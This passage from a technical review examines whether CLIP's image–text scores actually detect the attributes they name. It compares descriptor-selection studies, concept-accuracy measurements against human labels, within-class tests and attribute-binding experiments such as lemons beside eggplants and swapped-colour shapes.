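| GPT-3 descriptors only, as written | 15.50 | 9.60 | 17.91 |
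| Five selected from GPT-3's descriptors | 19.40 | 10.57 | 19.49 |
| Five selected from the larger pool | 23.80 | 14.40 | 28.20 |

Gare and colleagues argue that the selection method, not the vocabulary, makes attributes informative, because selection gained 3.9 points using GPT-3's own phrases. Their other results suggest that the vocabulary matters more. When they removed the limit of five phrases and weighted each phrase, GPT-3's pool scored 18.06% and the larger pool scored 45.53%. Both runs used the same selection method and 16 labelled pictures per class, so the 27-point difference comes from the phrases. Gare and colleagues also reject the idea that GPT-3's pool is too small or generic, but no selection method scored above 19.40% with it.

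The figure of 45.53% should also be compared with the score of a classifier that uses no phrases. Like DCLIP's average, a weighted sum of CLIP scores amounts to a single score against one combined vector. The phrase classifier therefore compares the image with one vector per class, built from phrases to fit the labelled pictures. An ordinary linear classifier can learn such a vector directly from the pictures, without any words. The same paper reports that one trained on CLIP's image vectors scored 24.46% with one labelled picture per class and 57.10% with 16, while the phrase classifier scored 23.17% and 45.53%. This shows that phrase scores keep a good part of the information in CLIP's image vectors, but not that CLIP finds the features the phrases name.

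The weights add little, since equal votes gave 45.25%. But equal votes can separate the classes only if their lists differ, so each class must have kept only part of the pool. Gare and colleagues don't specify where they cut the lists, so it's hard to judge whether a person could still read the lists as descriptions.

### The sketched strawberry

Gare and colleagues illustrate their diagnosis with strawberries. GPT-3's description of a strawberry is a small red fruit with green leaves, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless line drawing. "Red" should score low on such a drawing, which lowers the strawberry class's score relative to classes whose lists contain only shapes. Using the sketches to select phrases gives "heart-shaped" and "dotted", which fit a drawn strawberry.

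The example is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't test it, because Gare and colleagues selected the phrases for those experiments using ordinary ImageNet photographs and reused them unchanged on the sketches. GPT-3's descriptors keep 62% of their ImageNet accuracy on the sketches, compared with 57% for bare class names and 54% for the five phrases selected from the same pool. If colour words were the main problem, the descriptors would probably lose more accuracy than the names do.

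### One class prompt and three candidates

Ma and colleagues keep the class name but confine it to one prompt per class, so that the descriptions can't gain anything by rewording the name. Let $a_0$ be the image's CLIP score with the class prompt and $a_1$ to $a_m$ its scores with $m$ descriptions that don't contain the name. Apart from a constant factor, the class score is

$$S_c(x) = w\,a_0 + \frac{a_1 + \cdots + a_m}{m}$$

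The weight $w$ sets how much the class prompt counts. At $w = 0$ the prompt's score has no effect, and at a very large $w$ the method becomes plain CLIP.

The descriptions depend on the image. Plain CLIP first picks the three classes whose prompts score highest. Suppose these are albatross, penguin and gull. For each phrase $k$ in the pool, the method looks up its average score on labelled pictures of each class, written $s_{\text{alb},k}$ and so on, and computes the albatross's advantage:

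$$\Delta_k = s_{\text{alb},k} - \frac{s_{\text{pen},k} + s_{\text{gull},k}}{2}$$

The five phrases with the largest advantage become the albatross's descriptions, and the other two classes get theirs the same way. "Is a seabird" has no advantage because it fits all three, while "sailing through the air" should at least separate the albatross from the penguin. This selection compares the same text across different images, which is the safer use of CLIP scores. The look-up averages use 20 labelled pictures per class for flowers, 732 for ImageNet and 1,000 for the satellite images.

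The next table gives accuracy in per cent with ViT-B/32. Ma and colleagues report each result at whichever weight $w$ worked best, which slightly raises the accuracy in every row with descriptions. Useless descriptions should therefore score about the same as plain CLIP, since a large $w$ makes their effect negligible.

| Added to the single class prompt | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite | Places | Textures | Flowers |
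|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain CLIP) | 61.87 | 51.69 | 40.92 | 39.01 | 43.09 | 62.81 |
| Language model's descriptions, as written | 61.99 | 51.79 | 43.31 | 39.91 | 43.09 | 62.97 |
| The same, assigned to classes at random | 61.88 | 52.00 | 41.46 | 38.98 | 43.24 | 62.81 |
| The same, selected with images | 62.57 | 53.80 | 49.89 | 42.64 | 47.23 | 66.37 |
| Random characters, selected with images | 62.18 | 52.31 | 40.82 | 40.44 | 44.73 | 66.12 |

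Without selection, the descriptions barely help except on satellite images, and on birds and textures they do slightly worse than randomly assigned ones. Selected descriptions help on every dataset, though by only 0.7 points on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues suspect that the varied backgrounds in ImageNet pictures interfere with the selection.

### Setting the weight to zero

Ma and colleagues then set $w$ to zero, this time using descriptions written by Llama 3, a later language model. They say the class name provides no guiding information in this test.

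| Descriptions, with $w = 0$ | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite | Places | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 0.08 | 0.43 | 11.61 | 0.11 | 2.45 | 1.01 |
| Assigned by the language model | 11.65 | 3.47 | 28.11 | 21.36 | 17.77 | 3.19 |
| Selected with images | 50.16 | 41.53 | 43.24 | 36.36 | 43.09 | 51.52 |

The ImageNet scores of 11.65% for the language model's descriptions and 50.16% for the selection method are not comparable. The selection method still uses class prompts to narrow 1,000 classes down to three, and uses descriptions only to choose among those three. Plain CLIP ranks the right class first for 61.87% of ImageNet pictures, so the right class is among the top three at least that often, and picking one of the three at random would be right at least 20.6% of the time. The language model's descriptions scored well below that, and random assignment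 scored what one expects from guessing among 1,000 classes, so both must have been tested on all the classes.

To check whether the shortlist explains their gains, Ma and colleagues used the language model's own descriptions to score the same three candidates. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 61.99%. But the score in this check also included the class prompt, so a shortlist made from class prompts could hardly change the predicted class. They did not repeat the check with $w$ at zero, where it would matter most.

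It is fairer to compare the selected row with random choice among the three candidates, which is right at most a third of the time. The selected descriptions beat that on every dataset, so they carry information that separates similar-looking classes. But they are a poor substitute for the class name. On ImageNet, taking the class prompt's first choice would give 61.87% accuracy, almost 12 points more than choosing by the descriptions. The descriptions did better than the class prompt only on satellite images, by 2.3 points, and tied with it on textures.

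### Whether the selected words describe the pictures

Selection with labelled pictures doesn't require a phrase to be true, so it could in principle use words as arbitrary features. Running meaningless text through the same selection would test this, but neither paper did so for its main results without class names.

Ma and colleagues came closest, with the random characters in the last row of the earlier table. On five of the six datasets in that table, selected random characters beat the language model's descriptions as written. They achieved 93% of the gain that selected descriptions gave over plain CLIP on flowers, between 29% and 44% on ImageNet, birds, places and textures, and none of it on satellite images. So a substantial part of the benefit of selection doesn't depend on meaning, but real descriptions help more than random characters on most datasets. However, all of these figures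 include the class prompt. The "assigned at random" row in the table with $w = 0$ is a different control, because it uses real descriptions without selection.

Gare and colleagues tested random strings only in a linear classifier trained on all of ImageNet, with 1,024 texts in each pool. Accuracy was 65.37% with random strings, 71.05% with real attributes, and 73.10% with CLIP's image vectors and no text. The attributes' meaning therefore added 5.7 points. Random strings do well because even arbitrary directions preserve much of the information in the image vector. It is unknown how well they would do with five per class, where real phrases reach 19.40% or 23.80%.

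Another of their results also suggests that phrases can improve classification without fitting the classes. On iNaturalist, where the classes have scientific names, plain CLIP scored 3%. Adding attributes selected from a pool of about 600 raised this to 7.25%, although the pool consists largely of words for describing people.

Some of the phrases that Ma and colleagues list are sensible, such as "ski lifts" for a ski slope and "straight rows of crops" for farmland. But their method also chose "webbed feet" for an English cocker spaniel, "bushy eyebrows and beard" for a Bengal cat and "skaters wearing figure skates" for a ballroom. Such a phrase only needs to score slightly higher on pictures of its class than on pictures of the two rival classes. A few phrases contain the class name they are supposed to leave out, such as "ski slopes" for a ski slope and "ornamental bridges" for a bridge.

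An earlier method had the same weakness. Chiquier and colleagues repeatedly asked a language model to propose attributes, showing it how well earlier proposals had separated labelled pictures but never revealing the class names. They tested the method on five groups of five or six related species, where guessing would give 17% to 20% accuracy. GPT-3's descriptors without the class names scored between 16% and 28%, and the evolved attributes scored between 42% and 58%. For squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, the evolved attributes were the names of desert plants, which are wrong as descriptions of the grass and presumably describe its surroundings. Chiquier and colleagues present them as an example of how readable attributes expose bias in a dataset.

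### Where the two papers agree and differ

The papers by Gare and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues agree on the main findings, though they can seem to contradict each other because one reports a collapse and the other gives a qualified yes to the question in its title. Both groups find that descriptors add little when used just as a language model writes them, but that descriptors selected with images discriminate between classes. Both groups also accept the random-word result of Roth and colleagues.

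Ma and colleagues want descriptors to improve on the class name, so they use the name to find candidates and measure what descriptions add. Gare and colleagues ask whether descriptors can serve as evidence by themselves, and propose that any paper claiming to explain predictions through attributes should report accuracy without class names. This would improve on current practice, but accuracy without the name still measures how well phrases separate classes, and a phrase like "bushy eyebrows and beard" can contribute to it even if it is true of no cat. The figure would be more informative alongside the highest accuracy possible with perfect detection, which Vogel and colleagues calculated for birds, and the accuracy of random strings put through the same selection.

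## Comparing scores with human labels of the image

Class accuracy, with or without the class name in the prompt, gives only indirect evidence about whether CLIP detects features. A more direct test is to compare CLIP's scores with people's labels of what each photograph shows. A few datasets have such labels, including CUB, the set of 200 bird species used in the earlier tests. The scores barely agree with the labels on birds and agree much better on broader categories, but the better agreement may be because CLIP recognises the class.

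### High class accuracy, low concept accuracy

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, used OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a public reproduction of CLIP, to score each image against every attribute that experts had defined for its dataset. They compared these scores with the attribute labels and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the scores.

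| | CUB (birds) | RIVAL (broad everyday classes) | AwA2 (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attributes | 312 | 18 | 85 |
| Class accuracy, % | 75.84 | 95.63 | 90.14 |
| Concept accuracy, % | 24.43 | 58.85 | 49.02 |

It is hard to say how bad 24.43% is, because Selvaraj and colleagues don't explain how they turned scores into yes or no, and they give no chance level. Both can be partly reconstructed for CUB. Results for the same dataset in *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) imply that annotators marked about 32 of the 312 attributes in a typical picture. If concept accuracy means the share of all 312 yes-or-no answers that are right, answering "no" every time would score about 90%, and tossing a coin would score 50%. CLIP would be far below both, which would mostly reflect a cut-off so low that nearly every attribute counts as present.

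More likely, they took as many of the top-scoring attributes as the picture really has and counted how many were right. Chance would then be about 10%, and CLIP would score two to three times that. Their results support this reading, because they present 63.53% on CUB as the success of a corrected model, and on the first reading, always answering "no" would score higher. On either reading, scores on the three datasets aren't comparable, because chance depends on how many of a dataset's attributes are true of a typical picture.

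The labels in AwA2 apply to whole classes, so a horse seen from the front still counts as having a tail. The AwA2 figure therefore also doesn't test whether scores match what each picture shows.

Selvaraj and colleagues also looked at which attributes scored highest on individual birds, and found that CLIP tends to spread a bird's main colour over all its parts. A Vermilion Flycatcher has a red body and black wings, so this would raise its score for "red wings". They attribute the error to a known weakness of CLIP in tying attributes to the right objects. Their evidence is a handful of example pictures, and they don't count how often the error happens. If it is common, the score for "red wings" responds to red anywhere on the bird, not specifically to red on the wings.

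### A measure that needs no cut-off

Researchers don't need to turn scores into yes or no if they check only whether pictures with the concept score higher than pictures without it. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve ("the area" for short). It is the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen picture without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Debole and colleagues prefer the area to accuracy because it remains meaningful for rare concepts. Computing it separately for each text also avoids comparing scores between texts.

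Panousis and Marcos measured the area for CLIP's raw scores on CUB and on SUN, a dataset of scenes with 102 attributes. For comparison, they trained a linear predictor on CLIP's image vectors, using the human labels and no text.

| | CUB, ViT-B/16 | CUB, ViT-L/14 | SUN, ViT-B/16 | SUN, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.540 | 0.565 | 0.748 | 0.734 |
| Predictor trained on labels | 0.882 | 0.859 | 0.953 | 0.954 |

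CLIP's scores are close to chance on birds, and average precision, another measure of ranking, also shows this. With ViT-B/16, average precision was 16% on birds, compared with about 10% for a random order, and 32% on scenes, compared with about 7%.

The trained predictor shows that CLIP's image vectors contain much more information about the labels than the scores reveal. The vectors may not record each bird's beak and wings, though, since a predictor could also do well by recognising the species. The comparison may also favour the predictor if Panousis and Marcos pooled all attributes into one calculation. A trained predictor learns how common each attribute is, whereas the baseline of CLIP's scores varies from text to text for reasons unrelated to how common the attribute is.

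A high area for one concept doesn't show that the score reflects that concept if many other texts pick out the same pictures equally well, as we would expect if CLIP spreads a bird's main colour over its parts. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) checks for this in its evaluation of 200 concepts in images of human tissue. For each concept, it counts how many concepts in the list identify the same images with an area of at least 0.65.

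### Pictures of the same class

Recognising the class can't help CLIP if all the pictures belong to the same one. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) based a test on this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each trial they chose a class, a concept closely linked to it, and a second class that lacks the concept. One trial used Orchard Orioles, "long tail" and Least Auklets, and another used analogue clocks, "dial" and goldfish. They then scored three groups of pictures against the concept: pictures of the first class that show it, pictures of the first class that don't, and pictures of the second class.

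They did this for CUB, ImageNet, and MonumAI (908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles). The table gives mean CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | First class, concept present | First class, concept absent | Second class | Failure rate | Area within the first class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 | 0.485 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 | 0.495 |
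| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 | 0.550 |

The failure rate is how often, within the first class, the group without the concept scored higher than the group with it. A score unrelated to the concept would fail half the time, as CLIP did on birds. The rates of 0.40 are weak evidence that CLIP does better than chance on the other datasets, because Kazmierczak and colleagues list only nine or ten combinations of classes and concept per dataset, and ten tosses of a fair coin give four heads or fewer 38% of the time.

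For birds, Kazmierczak and colleagues got the presence labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a text describes, rather than from people. One concept was "brown or grayish body" for the Whip-poor-will, a bird that is brownish all over. If Grounding DINO drew no box, it may have missed a body in plain view. For ImageNet they used a dataset that outlines the parts of objects, and MonumAI has its own annotations of architectural elements. The areas under the curve for these two datasets are also close to 0.5, so faulty boxes can't be the whole explanation.

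Close-ups are a bigger problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures without the concept include many more close-ups, and that this raises those pictures' scores. A photograph of an oriole's head leaves out the tail but fills the frame with oriole, which may raise the score for anything CLIP associates with orioles and could cancel out a real effect of the tail. The raw score was useless as a detector in this test, but it may still contain some information about the concept. When they kept only the part of the score that came from object-related activity inside CLIP, the area under the curve on ImageNet rose from 0.495 to 0.596.

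### How recognising a class can pass for detecting a concept

The same scores look much better when the comparison crosses classes. The area can be estimated from the means and spreads that Kazmierczak and colleagues report, if the spreads describe single pictures and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. For two groups with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$,

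$$\text{area} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. On CUB, the standard deviations are 1.74 for the first class with the concept, 1.65 for the first class without it, and 2.06 for the second class.

- **Concept present against the second class:** the means differ by 2.85, the square root is 2.70, and the area is about 0.85.
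- **Concept present against concept absent, same class:** the means differ by −0.03, the square root is 2.40, and the area is about 0.50.
- **Concept absent against the second class:** the means differ by 2.88, the square root is 2.64, and the area is about 0.86.

In the last comparison, neither group shows the concept, yet the score separates them as well as in the first. The score must therefore depend on the species, or on something else that pictures of the same species share.

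A test on a whole dataset mixes the two kinds of comparison. Suppose it contains 100 orioles, of which 60 show their tails and 40 don't, and 100 auklets. The pictures without a long tail are then 40 orioles, against which the score wins half the time, and 100 auklets, against which it wins 85% of the time. The area for the whole dataset is

$$\frac{40 \times 0.50 + 100 \times 0.85}{140} = 0.75$$

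Adding nine more species like the auklet in this respect raises the figure to 0.84. The score detects tails no better than before, but a reader who sees only the final figure would think it detects them fairly well.

The most favourable result dates from 2023. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues reported an area of 0.8 on RIVAL10, a dataset of ten broad classes such as trucks and dogs, without training on any attribute labels. Of the 28 attributes they tested, 72% reached at least 0.75. They concluded that such scores are "relatively accurate" at predicting attributes.

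The reported figure covers all the classes together, with no separate figure for pictures within a class. RIVAL10's attributes differ so much between classes that a linear classifier given only the true attribute labels identifies the right class 94.5% of the time. An attribute like "wheels" applies to nearly every truck and to no dog, so a score that tracked only whether the picture showed a truck would predict it almost perfectly without detecting wheels. An area of 0.8 could therefore come from detecting the attribute, recognising the class, or a mixture of the two.

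In that experiment, Moayeri and colleagues also took the image vectors from a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet pictures, rather than from CLIP. They learned a linear map from these vectors into CLIP's space, then compared the mapped vectors with CLIP's text vectors. Their result is evidence about how well text can describe another network's features, but only indirect evidence about the CLIP score.

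They do offer some evidence from within classes. When they sorted the pictures of a class by their similarity to a text, the top and bottom of the list looked right. For "red food", the lowest-scoring pictures of American lobsters showed uncooked ones. Class recognition can't explain this, because every picture shows a lobster. But they compared only the two ends of the list, so there is no error rate for the pictures in between. Cooking is also easier to detect than the length of a tail, because it changes the whole animal's colour and usually its surroundings.

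The human check in the earlier *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which builds concept bottlenecks from CLIP scores, has a similar gap. Annotators looked at the ten pictures with the highest score for each concept and judged whether the concept applied. If the ten highest-scoring pictures for "red beak" all showed northern cardinals, the annotators would approve them whether CLIP responded to the beak or to the cardinal. They would also never see the pictures of red beaks that scored low.

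If the score separates species with the calculated area of 0.85, we would expect CLIP's area over the whole of CUB to exceed the 0.540 that Panousis and Marcos found. The choice of classes probably accounts for much of the difference. Kazmierczak and colleagues paired each species with one that lacks the concept, and the two were often very different birds, such as a gull and a warbler. Most attributes in CUB are colours and shapes that many species share, and it is harder to tell black wings from dark grey ones than to tell an oriole from an auklet.

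RIVAL10, SUN and CUB all have labels for individual pictures, so researchers could settle much of this without collecting new data. They would compute the area separately within each class that has pictures both with and without the attribute, then average the results.

### Whether the labels or the prompts are to blame

A score could also disagree with the labels because the labels are wrong. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that each CUB picture's labels come from a single online worker. They compared these labels with the majority vote for each species, which many concept bottlenecks use for training, and found that the two agree on only about 82% of picture–attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers the workers were most certain of raised agreement to about 84%, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement.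 Much of it comes from body parts that are hidden in the picture and from differences in appearance between males, females and young birds.

The effect of wrong labels on the area is easy to work out if the errors are random. Let $A$ be the true area, $a$ the share of pictures labelled "present" that really lack the concept, and $b$ the share labelled "absent" that really have it. The measured area is then

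$$0.5 + (1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

If a fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, a detector with a true area of 0.80 appears to have an area of 0.68. For it to appear as low as 0.54, $a$ and $b$ would have to add up to almost 0.9, which would make the labels nearly worthless. Models trained on CUB's single-picture labels predict those labels with areas of 0.64 to 0.70 in the experiments of Saralajew and colleagues, and higher in those of Panousis and Marcos, so the labels aren't that unreliable.

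The majority-vote labels are worse for testing detection, even though they look cleaner, because a model can get them all right just by recognising the species. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can reach accuracy far above 82% on these labels only by predicting features that the picture doesn't show.

The wording of the prompts is a more plausible explanation, at least for the poor result over the whole of CUB. The dataset's attributes have names like "wing color black", and web captions rarely read like that. The trained predictor did much better on the same image vectors, so the problem is probably the text, either because CLIP's text encoder handles these phrases badly or because no phrase would pick out such small features. Moayeri and colleagues averaged each concept over the standard CLIP templates, which may have improved their results. None of these studies compares the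 two approaches on the same pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Wording is a poorer explanation for the results within a class. Some of the concepts that Kazmierczak and colleagues used are ambiguous, such as "key" for a computer keyboard. But they scored pictures with and without the concept against the same text, and that text was clear enough for the first class to score well above the second. If CLIP had matched "long tail" to the wrong meaning altogether, we would not expect orioles to score higher than auklets.

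### Larger and newer encoders

Most of these measurements concern CLIP models of 2021 design, and there is little evidence so far that later models do better. In Panousis and Marcos's results, the larger ViT-L/14 did slightly better than ViT-B/16 on birds and slightly worse on scenes. *Super-class guided Transformer for Zero-Shot Attribute Classification* (2025) reports results on LSA, a dataset with thousands of attributes. Average precision was 2.63% for CLIP, 2.58% for BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, and 5.80% for a model built for predicting attributes. All three figures are low partly because most of the attributes are very rare.

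Specialised training hasn't removed the problem either. Selvaraj and colleagues tested PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology, on images of white blood cells labelled with 31 attributes. Its scores gave 42.56% accuracy, compared with 66.11% for a predictor they trained on the labels using the same image encoder.

None of these comparisons was made within a single class. Kazmierczak and colleagues did compare within classes, but they tested only CLIP models with vision transformers and left other models, such as LLaVA, for later work. Their finding may not carry over to encoders like SigLIP 2, which were trained differently.

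### Hidden parts and different parts

In the within-class test, "absent" usually means that the bird has the feature but the image doesn't show it. If an Orchard Oriole's tail is outside the frame, "long tail" is still true of the bird, so a high score is a mistake only if scores should reflect what is visible. Scores in a concept bottleneck should, because a user who reads "long tail" in an explanation will assume that the model found one in the image. Annotators don't always limit their labels to what is visible. Saralajew and colleagues show a CUB photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, but the annotator had marked attributes of its body and tail.

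Images with hidden parts also don't test how CLIP would respond to a part that is visible but looks different. In the trial with "black wingtips", Kazmierczak and colleagues compared Herring Gulls that show black wingtips with Herring Gulls for which Grounding DINO found none. Few, if any, of the second group would have had visible wingtips of another colour.

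## Testing unusual and swapped attributes

Researchers have tested how CLIP responds to attributes by using pictures of objects with unusual attributes (a red lemon) or captions with the attributes swapped ("blue cube and red sphere" for a red cube and a blue sphere). CLIP can miss an attribute altogether, so that "red" scores no higher on a red lemon than on a yellow one, or it can detect the red but assign it to the wrong object. For large objects in plain colours, CLIP usually detects the colour but is very prone to assigning it to the wrong object.

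### Lemons beside eggplants

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, combined photographs of 13 kinds of fruit and vegetable on white backgrounds into 494 pictures, each showing two different kinds side by side. They scored each picture against five sentences of the form "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple", using red, yellow, green, orange and purple, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For pictures of a single object, they wrote "the object" instead of naming it. They then repeated the test with generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. The table shows the percentage of times each colour scored highest.

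| Picture | Colour of the object asked about | Colour of the other object |
|---|---|---|
| One object, usual colour | 92.9 | – |
| One object, unusual colour | about 80 | – |
| Two objects, usual colours | 1.1 | 93.2 |
| Two objects, unusual colours | 43.6 | 51.7 |

The single objects in unusual colours are similar to the white crow. CLIP chose the actual colour about four times in five, whereas it would have chosen yellow for a red lemon if the score for "yellow" only reflected whether the picture shows a lemon. The paper doesn't break down the errors, so in some of them CLIP may still have chosen the object's usual colour.

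When a picture showed two unusually coloured objects, CLIP chose one of their two colours 95% of the time, compared with 40% for guessing. It detected the colours but was no better than a coin toss at matching them to the objects.

The result for usual colours is stranger, because CLIP almost always chose the wrong object's colour. (A chart caption in the paper gives 80% instead of 93.2%, but the pattern is the same.) Yamada and colleagues suggest that the word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow, but not for the eggplant, and that "purple" partly stands in for "eggplant". "Purple lemon" would therefore fit the whole picture better than "yellow lemon".

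A simple model shows how this could happen, though it is a reconstruction and not part of the paper. Suppose the vector of a text is the sum of the vectors of its words, the vector of a picture is the sum of the vectors of what it shows, and CLIP scales both sums to length 1. Let every word vector have length 1 and be at right angles to the others, except that each object has cosine $c$ with its usual colour. The picture's vector is then lemon + yellow + eggplant + purple. "Yellow lemon" and "purple lemon" overlap with it equally before scaling. But "yellow" and "lemon" point partly the same way, so their sum is longer and scaling shrinks it more. The scores are

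$$S_{\text{yellow lemon}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad S_{\text{purple lemon}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

With $c = 0.5$, these are 0.71 and 0.87, so purple scores higher. With $c = 0$, they are equal. If the lemon is red and the eggplant green, and neither colour is linked to either object, "red lemon" and "green lemon" also score equally, much as in the last row of the table.

If the model is right, the error should shrink as the link between the words weakens. Yamada and colleagues tested this with words that a database of general knowledge ranks as more or less related to an object, and found a noisy trend in that direction. The error persisted when they changed the objects' positions and the wording, even to "The color of [object] is not [color]", so the sentence's grammar seems to matter little. In 356 rendered scenes, they found the same pattern for parts as well as colours, such as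 the leaves of a plant or the wheels of a car.

Further training can replace this error with another. Yamada and colleagues added a network on top of CLIP that processes image and text together, and trained it to answer questions about photographs. Its accuracy on two objects rose from 1.1% to 35.2% when the objects had their usual colours, but fell from 43.6% to 21.6% when the colours were unusual. With unusual colours, it answered with a colour absent from the picture about 70% of the time. The researchers suspect it had learned which colours objects usually have. This error is worse for a concept score, because the colour comes from the object's name instead of the picture.

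### Coloured shapes and complete captions

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on computer-rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, with no colour tied to a particular shape. CLIP had to choose the correct label from five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the image contained one object, CLIP was right 92% to 98% of the time on three subsets of the data.

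With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the choices for the cube were "red cube", "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random labels. Accuracy on the three subsets fell to 27%, 7% and 31%. The subset with 7% accuracy had only two correct labels, brown cube and green cylinder. A model that recognised every colour and shape but ignored the pairing would choose among the first three labels at random and be right 33% of the time. CLIP's errors fit that description, since all but 1.5% of its errors in the subset where it scored 31% had either the colour or the shape right.

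Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, object to both of these designs because the texts describe only one of the two objects. If a picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" mentions a feature of each object, so it may match the whole picture better than "yellow sphere" does, and CLIP learned to match whole pictures. They instead compared complete captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube". CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time on rendered shapes and 50% and 51% on two sets of rendered animals in unusual colours, where guessing would score 50%. With complete captions, CLIP no longer picks the wrong answer more often than the right one, but it does little or no better than guessing at matching colours to objects.

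The objection is fair if the question is whether CLIP can pair attributes with objects at all. But a descriptor such as "red wings" is never a complete caption, so scoring concepts with CLIP resembles the lemon test, where the rest of the picture can pull the score towards the wrong text. CLIP also tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts, which looks like the same failure within a single animal. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) reports a similar error when matching single words to small image patches, where an attribute word is often matched to a patch of the wrong object.

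CLIP's errors are less extreme on ordinary photographs. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on 28,748 cases made from labelled photographs, each cropped to contain two objects. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. For a crouched cat beside an open door, the wrong caption was "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, scored 88%.

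These figures may overstate both models' ability. Lewis and colleagues note that later work showed a model can solve some of these cases without seeing the picture, because one caption is implausible. For example, "the open cat" is unlikely to be right whatever the photograph shows. The rendered shapes avoid this problem, since a yellow cube is as plausible as a red one.

### Reading the pairing from each encoder

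CLIP could fail because its vectors don't record which colour belongs to which object, or because the image and text encoders record this in different ways. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with probes, linear classifiers trained on CLIP's finished vectors. For each shape or animal, a probe had to predict its colour in a scene with two objects. They trained one set of probes on image vectors and another on text vectors, and tested both on pairs of coloured objects that didn't occur together in training. With eight colours, guessing would give 12.5% accuracy.

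| Scenes | Choosing between swapped captions | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | 56 | 96 | 100 |
| Rendered animals | 50 | 95 | 100 |

The colour of each object can therefore be read almost perfectly from either vector, although the CLIP score between them misses it.

But a probe can find information that the encoder never learned to use. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the colours in a scene, not to pair them with shapes. Given only the two colours, a probe would name the right one about 56% of the time, counting scenes where both objects share a colour. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the encoders kept some information about which colour went with which shape, even though their training didn't require it. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models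 bind concepts?* that probes could identify objects with 60% accuracy from an untrained network's text vectors and 71% from its image vectors.

A visual search test is more convincing because its control, an untrained network, did no better than guessing. Each picture contained green spheres and red cubes, and a linear classifier had to decide whether there was also one red sphere, which it couldn't tell from colour or shape alone. With CLIP's image vectors, accuracy stayed above 80% for scenes of up to 35 objects. This suggests that training teaches the image encoder something about which colour goes with which shape. But when Koishigarina and colleagues scored the pictures against captions, CLIP did no better than guessing.

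To check that the two encoders are merely misaligned, Koishigarina and colleagues left both unchanged and multiplied the text vectors by a matrix $A$, so that the score became $x \cdot (A\,t)$ instead of $x \cdot t$. They trained $A$ to score correct captions above others, including swapped ones. Accuracy at choosing between swapped captions rose to 95% on new combinations of shapes and to 94% on animals. On the photographs used by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, it rose only from 63% to 69%, with a smaller CLIP model. The information is easy to align for images with eight colours and a few shapes, but it's less clear how much of it a single matrix can recover from real scenes.

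Uselis and colleagues explain why each encoder can record the pairing without the score reflecting it. They found that a scene's vector is roughly the sum of one vector per object, so a probe can detect the "red cube" part. But CLIP seems to have no general rule for building that part from "red" and "cube". They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes with unseen combinations. The predicted vectors usually had the right colours and shapes, but for the image encoder they indicated the right objects less than 20% of the time. If each encoder stores "red cube" as a separate item, the two need not store it in the same direction.

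### From captions to object-driven scores

The usual explanation for these errors starts with CLIP's training data and has three steps:

1. Captions nearly always name the main object in a picture, but mention only a few of its attributes.
2. To pick the right caption from a batch, CLIP can usually rely on the objects and rarely needs the attribute or its pairing.
3. The text vector for an attribute therefore points partly towards the objects that usually have it, so its score rises when those objects appear.

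The evidence for the claim about captions comes mainly from Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. They first ruled out a simpler explanation, that object words are more common than attribute words, because attribute words are more frequent in LAION-2B, a public collection of web images with captions. They argue that what matters is how likely a caption is to mention something when the picture shows it. "Red" can be a common word even if most captions of red things leave it out.

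Researchers trained five models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other features. Each model's captions always mentioned one chosen feature and mentioned one of the others at random. Each model's vectors came to depend most on the feature that its captions always mentioned. In another experiment, the researchers kept the pictures the same and added more attributes to the captions, which reduced the models' bias towards the digit. This is good causal evidence, but it comes from an artificial setting in which the researchers controlled every caption.

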